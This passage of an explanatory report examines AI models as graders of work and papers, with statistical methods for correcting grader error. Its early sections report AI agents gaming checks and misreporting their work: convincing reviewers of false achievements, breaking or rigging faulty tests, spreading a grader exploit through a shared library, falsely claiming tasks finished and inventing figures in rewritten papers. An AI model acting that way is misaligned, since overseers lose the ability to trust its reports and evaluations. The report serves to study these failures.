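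Greenblatt had other AI agents review the work, which is close to what the proposal recommends. On straightforward tasks, a separate reviewer usually assessed the work reasonably well. On harder ones, the write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. He also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately if it had already been through regular AI reviews during the work, as Goodhart's law would predict.

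He suspects the cause is training on tasks that are hard to check, where graders rewarded work that looked finished. His remedies, including checklists and fresh reviewers, solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, and he had to tailor them by hand.

One way to protect a reviewer is to show it the work without the author's account of it. This is possible with code, which a reviewer can run. A memo or research report is itself the author's account, so the reviewer has nothing else to examine unless someone supplies the sources or data behind it.

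These observations are one researcher's experience, and Greenblatt says he pushes models to their limits in ways most users don't. Several people who replied to the post recognised the pattern. One described Opus 4.6 breaking a test several times a week and then saying the test had already been failing. An employee of an AI company replied that current models still generally admit their mistakes when asked and do not plot to hide them, and Greenblatt largely agreed. Others thought some of the failures were ordinary incompetence, or pointed out that people in large organisations also try to look more successful than they are.

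Greenblatt expected rapid improvement. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. These estimates were for tasks as hard for the models of that time as his tasks were for Opus 4.6. He was much less hopeful about work on which experts disagree.

Anthropic announced improvements in many of these behaviours with a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own tests on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of cases OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. These tasks are designed to elicit cheating and false claims, so ordinary users should expect much lower rates.

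### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that training on approval discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers tend to miss. They are writing about AI safety research, but the reasoning applies to any work that reviewers check imperfectly.

Suppose a model's reports contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones remain. At the same rates, reviewers will then catch 9 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, or 28% of the remaining 90.

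In this example the reports have improved, and the number of missed errors has fallen from 90 to 65. But a reader who still believes that review catches 55% of errors will trust the reports too much. If review finds 25 errors, that reader will assume about 20 remain, when the true number is 65.

The argument is theoretical, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors by current models are still fairly easy to catch. The argument also depends on reviewers consistently missing certain kinds of error. If they missed errors at random, training would reduce every kind equally and the catch rate would stay the same. The earlier evidence that model graders share mistakes makes it more likely that reviewers miss the same kinds consistently.

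### Cheating that spreads once accepted

A false pass can also influence later work if other agents see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test.

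When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke this rule. Telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, without changing the rule, raised the number of cheats from 4 out of 68 to 30 out of 68.

Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record and still showed other agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat.

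The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a similar episode from a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Knowledge of the flaw spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that honest code could not pass, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than the models Greenblatt used, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

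Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. A team that uses an automatic grader should therefore delete any cheat it finds in the shared record, because agents can still see the method if the cheat is only marked as rejected.

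## Research papers as a test of the proposal

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other researchers read it, criticise it and usually score it. Model graders now do some of this work, so peer review tests all four premises at once. A research paper is long, and its worst fault may be in an experiment that the text describes only briefly. Experts judge the same papers, so the models' judgments can be compared with theirs. Many authors write with the help of a model, perhaps the one that will grade them. Acceptance at a leading conference can change a career, so authors have a strong reason to tailor their papers to the grader.

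Conferences are turning to language models for peer review because human reviewers are running short. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that writes a whole paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

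Human judgments of papers are an unreliable standard. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

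### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against AI reviewers. The researchers used all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The detector Pangram had labelled 21% of them fully AI-generated. To check those labels, the researchers found 58 reviews that submitting authors had publicly alleged were AI-written. Pangram had labelled 50 of these fully AI-generated and two fully human.

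They also ran a simulation in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers. They prompted the models to apply "incredibly high standards", but GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers. The table shows how closely different reviewers' scores matched.

| Reviewers compared | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude | 0.49 |
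| GPT-5.1 and a person | 0.26 |
| Claude and a person | 0.12 |
| Either model and a person | 0.15 |
| Two people, same 60 papers | 0.14 |
| Two people, all ICLR papers | 0.18 |

Baumann and colleagues emphasise that the models agreed with each other (0.49) far more than with people (0.15). But two people agreed with each other no more than a model and a person did, so the low agreement between models and people is not evidence that the models judged papers worse than a typical reviewer.

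The correlation of 0.49 between the two models is harder to dismiss. If models and people applied the same standard and differed only in how noisily they applied it, the correlation between a model and a person should be about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. GPT-5.1's correlation reached that level, but Claude's was less than half of it. The two models therefore seem to have agreed partly on something that the human reviewers were not scoring, although 60 papers are too few to be sure.

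The models' written comments were also alike. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 for the models and 0.81 for people. Reviews of different papers averaged 0.65 for GPT-5.1, 0.55 for Claude and 0.47 for people. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers.

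The difference was much smaller in the real ICLR reviews. AI-generated reviews of different papers averaged 0.486 and the others 0.467, and the gap halved when Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of similar length. Real reviewers presumably used many prompts, while the simulation used one. A conference that ran a single system on every paper would be closer to the simulation, so the simulation's larger figures are the relevant ones for full automation.

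### Whose scores predicted acceptance

Baumann and colleagues then asked which scores better predicted ICLR's decisions. They used AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On the 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, the average score from human-written or human-assisted reviews reached 0.822, compared with 0.710 for AI-generated reviews. Baumann and colleagues interpret this gap as a practical drawback of relying on reviewers that all assess papers in similar ways.

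That conclusion goes too far, because the scores helped to produce the decisions. The senior researchers who decide on papers read the reviews first, so a score that influenced them would predict their decision even if it was a poor measure of the paper's quality. AI-generated reviews also influenced them, but probably less, because there were fewer of them and anyone who recognised one may have discounted it. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap was less than half as large (0.798 against 0.751).

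It is also unclear whether a model or a human reviewer chose the scores in the AI-generated reviews. The detector labels only the text, and a reviewer who had a model write the comments may still have chosen the score. A fairer test would use scores that are known to come from a model and that nobody saw before deciding on the paper.

### Rewriting a paper for a higher score

The same study also tested whether authors could raise an AI reviewer's score without doing new science. A model received the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, then rewrote the paper, aiming for a score of 10 out of 10. It could not run experiments. Baumann and colleagues tried four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models on the 60 papers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, at about 25 cents per paper.

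They call this "paper laundering" and attribute the gain mainly to style. Rewriting added 78% more hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" than it removed, and 45% more emphatic words such as "robust". But a rewrite can make a paper clearer, and adding "may" to an overconfident claim makes it more accurate. The rewriter also had a list of the reviewer's objections, as any author has when revising. Without human scores for the new versions, we can't tell how much of the 0.45 gain the papers deserved.

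The invented material is better evidence of a problem. Baumann and colleagues read five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One had gained a section of made-up accuracy figures, and another had gained a new theorem whose proof did not appear in the original. These papers scored higher even though they had become less trustworthy. Five papers picked for their large gains can't show how often this happens, and a human reviewer might also have missed the made-up figures.

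A rewrite that impresses one human reviewer may annoy the next, but the same rewriting raised scores from all three models. If every author did it, much of the advantage would cancel out, but authors who refused would fall behind. The papers would also sound more alike, since the abstracts and introductions of the rewritten papers were 6.5% more similar to one another than those of the originals.

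### Finding errors

Baumann and colleagues' evidence is mostly about scores, but reviewers also have to find mistakes, and models have done much better at that. Biswas and colleagues describe a trial at AAAI in which each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. The system examined each paper in five stages, using tools to run code and search the literature, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

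Authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each rating one review. The AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

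The respondents had volunteered and knew which reviews came from a model. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the overall gaps partly reflect who answered. Authors also favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. An author may well resent a human reviewer who recommended rejection, whereas the AI reviewer could not make recommendations.

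Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on opinion. They used a model to insert one flaw at a time into published papers, producing 783 altered versions. Another model then checked whether each review mentioned the flaw.

| Type of flaw | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of the method | 52% | 75% |
| Definition of the problem | 35% | 67% |
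| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system caught more flaws of every type than a single prompt did, but the test did not count false alarms. The system was weakest on significance, which covers how the work compares with earlier research. The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of those flaws, but the system left some of them out of its final review.

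*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of AI reviewers. The study used 124 papers that academics had sent to a Harvard-run service for comments before submitting them to a journal. The service pays its expert reviewers well, and 88% of the authors surveyed rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews in pairs and preferred Claude's on every criterion, and former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred Claude's. Claude's reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

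The editors' verdict matters most because two models may have similar preferences. To test for that, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. In one, which covered 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed points than ChatGPT. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Newer models may explain part of the change in results.

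But the Harvard service tells its reviewers to help the author rather than focus on whether the paper meets a journal's standard. The result is good evidence that a model can write useful criticism, but it doesn't show that a model can tell which papers are best.

### Ranking papers

Ranking requires a score, and *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tests one produced by AIPR, a commercial reviewing system that Georgantas founded and sells. He fixed his analysis plan before comparing any score with an outcome. The sample was 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them rejected. The models' training data ended before ICLR announced its decisions, so the models could not have memorised them.

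AIPR's score separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.82. This is a fairer test than the comparison of ICLR reviews, because a model certainly produced the score and the score did not influence the decisions. The AUC for human-written reviews was also 0.82, but the samples differ. A third of Georgantas's accepted papers were "orals", which a conference selects for a talk, and these tend to be easier to tell from rejected papers. ICLR's decisions also rested partly on AI-generated reviews, so some of the agreement between AIPR's score and the decisions may be agreement between models.

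The table divides the papers into five bands of roughly equal size.

| AIPR score | Share that ICLR rejected | Share that were orals |
|---|---|---|
| 44 to 63 | 90% | 3% |
| 64 to 66 | 77% | 4% |
| 67 to 69 | 45% | 16% |
| 70 to 71 | 35% | 18% |
| 72 to 81 | 18% | 33% |

Georgantas claims only that a low score can flag weak papers for a closer look. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and accepts about 274 of them, the same rate as ICLR. In the sample, the lowest score band held 53 of the 150 rejected papers and 6 of the 150 accepted ones. At those rates, AIPR would flag about 268 papers, and the conference would reject 257 of them. Another 469 papers that the conference would reject would go unflagged. The flags are useful for deciding which papers to check first, but someone still has to check them because the other 11 flagged papers deserve to be accepted.

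Most of this ability came from the model. On a subset of 100 papers, a one-paragraph prompt to GPT-5.4 reached an AUC of 0.80, and the full AIPR system, running on the same model, reached 0.87, a difference that could be due to chance. AIPR's scores were steadier, typically varying by 0.7 points between runs, compared with 2.8 for the short prompt. Some of that steadiness may come from AIPR's narrow range of scores, which leaves less room for variation between runs.

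Another model might give very different scores. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and two years of ICLR, chosen to balance accepted and rejected work. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the human reviewers had, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers had. A constant difference like this does not affect the ranking, but it makes a pass mark set for one model useless for another.

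Li and colleagues also conclude that models overrate weaker papers. Some of this would happen with any second reviewer, because papers can be rejected partly for having drawn harsh reviewers, and a new reviewer will on average be kinder to them. The differences in what the models criticised are harder to explain that way. Several models criticised papers more than people did for leaving out details needed to repeat the work. Nearly all of them criticised clarity less, perhaps because a model can follow prose that would confuse a human reader.

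### Deciding what to accept

A system that ranks papers well can still make bad decisions about which to accept. Georgantas tried accepting every paper that scored at least 60. AIPR scored almost every paper above 60, so its balanced accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing. The one-paragraph prompt ranked the papers slightly less well but reached 72%. A different pass mark would help AIPR, but someone has to choose it and check it again whenever the model changes.

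The errors also matter more when there is no second check. Georgantas examined weak papers that AIPR had scored highly and found that reviewers had often rejected them because they were competent but contributed too little, or because they had a defect that only a new experiment or a reworked proof would reveal. In the AAAI survey, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was their poor judgement of novelty and importance. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

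Conferences have no common rule on using language models to review papers. NeurIPS banned them from core reviewing tasks in 2025, while ICLR allowed them in 2026. ICML 2026 had two policies, one prohibiting any use of a model in reviewing and one permitting limited help. Baumann and colleagues recount that the organisers hid watermarks in the PDFs to catch reviewers who broke the ban they had agreed to. The organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

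The real number of violations was probably much higher. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an anonymous survey after the conference, in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted a use that it did not allow. ICML had randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies, and the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But because so many people ignored the rules, the experiment compared two policies more than it compared reviewing with and without AI.

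NeurIPS 2026 took a more direct approach, randomly assigning reviewers to work alone, with a model they could use freely, or with more structured help from a model. Senior reviewers then judged the results without knowing which group each came from.

None of these trials scored the effort behind a paper, though reviewers care about it. The signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated. Like LessWrong's moderators, they want authors to stand behind what they submit, and AI prose makes it harder to assume that they do. The signatories acknowledge that such prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and they ask publishers to find better assurances before sending papers out for review.

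Readers of reviews have the same worry about reviewers. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) explains why PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, is revising its policy. Some reviewers had apparently used AI without declaring it. Others had declared it properly but were publishing many reviews in quick succession. The warning sign in the second case was the timing, which no grader could have found in the text of a single review.

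### Research carried out by AI agents

AI agents can now both do research and write the paper. To find out how good the results are, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing time for experiments. The people who had spent months on the same questions then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

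The expert reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject"). The agents had done all the engineering, including literature searches and hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the promising ones too early and wrote papers that the reviewers found hard to follow. One agent tried a few unsuccessful methods and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

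Model graders had reviewed drafts of the same papers. The most important was a separate agent that saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form. It never recommended acceptance in any round, but its usual verdict of "weak reject" was milder than the experts'. Of three outside reviewing tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other two were much less favourable. Both agents gave too much weight to the Stanford tool's favourable verdict and cited it in their final reports.

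The model graders also found many of the faults that the experts found. For example, the separate reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not prove that no such method could work. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats to their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments.

This is encouraging evidence that model graders can criticise bad research, but it can't show that they recognise good research. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a grader that rejected everything would also have agreed with the experts, because both papers were bad. The experts also knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the team were already known to doubt that AI research would soon accelerate out of control. The team repeated one of the experiments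 with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures.

Unlike Greenblatt's coding agents, these agents did not oversell their results. They dropped attractive claims that failed their tests, and Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test in which AI agents were less honest about their results (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to invent a way of training models that worked as well as a recent human method they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. Epoch could correct for this because it measured how much the new training methods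 improved performance instead of relying on the write-ups.

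## Drawing sound conclusions from a grader that makes mistakes

A council with 1,000 memos can have people check some of them to find out how often its grader is wrong, although it cannot measure the memos' quality as directly as Epoch AI measured its agents' training methods.

Error rates found in this way can correct an average but not a single verdict. If a grader passes one bad memo in five, the council can estimate how many of the passed memos are bad, but it can't tell which ones. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested 33 grader set-ups against 4,501 ratings that people with experience in the relevant job had given to AI-written work. Adjusting the graders' scores to fit the workers' ratings removed nearly all of the average error, but the adjusted scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Each piece of work had only one human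 rating, so some of the unexplained variation is probably disagreement among workers.

Without an adjustment, the averages were badly wrong too. The workers found 61.1% of the work acceptable, while the graders' estimates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Most of the graders were better than chance at telling which of two answers a worker preferred, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. One grader's average score was only 0.12 points too high on a nine-point scale, but so many of its scores fell just above the pass mark that it overstated the share of acceptable work by 17 percentage points.

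### Correcting a pass rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that passes or fails work. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of good work that it passes, and its false-pass rate, *f*, is the share of bad work that it passes. If a share *t* of all the work is good, the grader's pass rate *r* will be

*r* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

The first term counts the good work that passes and the second counts the bad work that passes. Solving for *t* gives the true share of good work:

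*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose the council's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-pass rate of 20%, and passes 30% of the memos. The true share of good memos is then (0.30 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 14%. For 1,000 memos, the numbers are:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
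|---|---|---|---|
| Good memos | 129 | 14 | 143 |
| Bad memos | 171 | 686 | 857 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Only 129 of the 300 passed memos (43%) are good, while 98% of the failed ones are bad. These shares depend on how many of the memos are good overall, as well as on the grader. If three-quarters of the memos were good, 93% of those the same grader passed would be good, but only 73% of those it failed would be bad. A buyer therefore can't judge how far to trust a pass from a supplier's advertised error rates alone.

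The errors also make systems look more alike than they are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that a raw pass rate is too high when the true share of good work is below *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), and too low when it is above. For the council's grader, that point is 67%, so an author whose memos are good 90% of the time would get a pass rate of 83%.

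Even a small false-pass rate matters when the grader is looking for something rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The formula lowers a raw match rate of 5%, typical of pairs that included a human reviewer, to about 2%, but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%, typical of two AI reviewers. The correction therefore strengthens the evidence that AI reviewers repeat one another.

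The corrected figure is only as reliable as the estimates of *s* and *f*. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV. A council that has checked very few bad memos would likewise have an imprecise estimate of its false-pass rate.

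If the council's grader passed only 15% of a large new batch, the formula would give −7%. That result is impossible, so at least one of the error rates must no longer apply.

The formula fails if the grader passes everything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them found 23 distinct defects. A check that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a false-pass rate of 100%, so *s* − *f* is zero and the formula gives no answer. In another set of 220 conversations, the language model used for grading flagged a possible bug in 125, but the final verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests. Anyone relying on an automatic pass should therefore find out which problems could have caused a fail.

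### Combining human and model verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for scientific data, needs no separate error rates. It takes the grader's average over all the work and adds the average difference between the human and model verdicts on a checked sample:

estimate = grader's average on all the work + (human average − grader's average) on the sample

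Suppose the grader passes 70% of 10,000 memos. People check a random 200 and pass 58%, while the grader passed 69% of the same 200. The estimated share of all 10,000 memos that people would pass is 0.70 + (0.58 − 0.69) = 0.59.

The grader's verdicts help to correct the human figure of 58% for chance, since a random sample may contain slightly better or worse memos than the rest. The grader passed a slightly smaller share of the sampled memos than of all the memos, so the method raises the human figure by one percentage point, to 59%.

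The benefit depends on how often the grader and the people disagree. If they disagree on 15% of the sample, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 5.2 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the human verdicts alone. If they disagree on 30%, the margin grows to about 7.5 points, and the council would have done better to ignore the grader. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) reports real cases of both kinds. Adding an unadjusted grader's verdicts improved precision on one task as much as 2% more human labels would have, but on a coding task it reduced precision as much as discarding 40% of the human labels would have. The poor grader made the estimate less precise but not misleading, because the 95% intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time.

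A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this waste by weighting the grader's verdicts according to how well they correlate with the human ones. If the grader's verdicts are no help in predicting the human ones, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate is close to the average of the human verdicts alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this version more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

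Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the checked work comes from a different batch than the unchecked work. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-pass rate of 20%, the grader overstates the share of good work by 5 points if half the memos are good, but by 16 points if only 14% are. A council that measured the 5 points on last year's memos and subtracted them from this year's 30% would report 25% instead of 14%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 14%, because it assumes only that the grader's sensitivity and false-pass rate have stayed the same. A test in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage. When the share of good work differed between the checked and unchecked batches, Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the error of the paper's own method reached 14 points.

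That assumption is reasonable when the same authors write better or worse memos from one month to the next. It is much less safe when the authors change, because graders in several earlier studies graded AI-written work, or work from their own model family, differently from other work. It is better to check a random sample of the current memos, and PPI++ is then usually the better method.

### When the worse system scores higher

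Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the good work from each of two AI systems. System A's work is good 50% of the time, and the grader passes 10% of its bad work. System B's work is good only 45% of the time, but it is better presented, and the grader passes 30% of its bad work. Their scores are:

A: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 50%

B: 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 57%

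Grading more work would only make the council more confident in the wrong system. Correcting each system's score with the grader's error rates on that system's work recovers the true figures, 50% for A and 45% for B. But if the council measured the error rates on A's work and used them for both systems, it would put B at (0.57 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 59%, which would increase B's false lead from 7 points to 9.

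*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions with known answers, and Mistral Large graded their responses. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
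| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real lead for Gemma into an apparent deficit of 33 points. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity exceeded its false-pass rate by only 9 points for Gemma, compared with 38 for Qwen. Because the formula divides by this difference, a small difference magnifies any mistake in the error rates. PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

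Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each system and being suspicious if the values differ. That would have given a clear warning in biology. In mathematics, the two values were close enough to look safe, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when there was almost no difference between the systems. It is safer to check some of each system's work.

A ranking can also reverse without any difference in presentation. Imagine a grader that answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and passes any answer that matches its own. One system gets the same 80 right and 5 more. It shares the grader's mistakes on the other 15, so it scores 95. A better system gets the same 80 right and 15 more, shares only 5 mistakes, and scores 85. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this happens whenever every system gets right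 everything the grader does. It also shows that high agreement with people does not prevent such errors. A grader that agrees with people on 90% of each system's work could overrate one system by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so agreement alone can establish a ranking only when the true gap is more than 20 points.

### How many human labels a grader can save

A council that has to check memos anyway may not need the grader to estimate the share of good ones. Suppose 14% of the memos are good and people check 200 at random. Their verdicts alone give an estimate with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the council instead uses those 200 memos to estimate the grader's error rates, then applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to the grader's verdicts on 1,000 others, the margin is about 9 points. The margin is wider because this method uses the human verdicts only to estimate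 the grader's error rates, even though they measure the share of good memos directly.

Lee and colleagues worked out that a grader equally accurate on good and bad work must be right at least 85% of the time to help, even in the most favourable case, where half the work is good. At 90% accuracy, it helps only if between 17% and 83% of the work is good. None of the seven graders they tested on votes between chatbots met these conditions, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met them on an easier benchmark.

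Those results concern Rogan-Gladen, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit for every unbiased method, meaning every method whose estimates are right on average. If the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, even unlimited verdicts from it help no more than doubling the number of human labels would. A council that needs 1,000 human checks without a grader will still need at least 500 with such a grader.

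The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues show that the best unbiased method multiplies the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and model verdicts. They then show that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the grader's verdicts are correct no more often than the author's work is good, which makes the largest possible multiple 2.

For example, suppose 90 of an author's 100 answers are right and the grader makes 10 mistakes. If it wrongly fails 10 good answers and catches all 10 bad ones, *ρ*² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the grader. If it wrongly fails 5 good answers and passes 5 bad ones, each label is worth only 1.25. If it passes all 10 bad answers, it has passed everything, and its verdicts add no information. The grader is 90% accurate in all three cases, but with so few bad answers, ten mistakes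 are enough to remove much or all of the information from its verdicts.

The theorem assumes that human and model verdicts are both pass or fail, that people check a random sample, and that the grader is right at least half the time. Most importantly, it assumes that the grader is no more accurate than the author. That last assumption often fails when checking is much easier than producing, as with a Sudoku or an answer the grader can compare with a reliable reference. It also fails when a strong model grades a weak one. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the author, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Letting the grader give probabilities instead of pass or fail helps somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit of 2 for prediction-powered inference in that case.

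In their experiments, savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. With pass-or-fail verdicts on multiple-choice questions, the multiple exceeded 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Lyu and Thompson tested newer graders on workplace tasks and also found small gains at most. Better models alone will not remove the limit, because it depends on how the grader compares with the author, and authors can use the better models too.

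### Which work people should check

Every method here depends on people checking a random sample of the same kind of work. Checking only the memos that the grader failed would reveal nothing about its false-pass rate, because every false pass is among the memos it passed. In its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating model graders against human judgments on a representative sample. The network, whose members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, also suggests prediction-powered inference and periodic human review.

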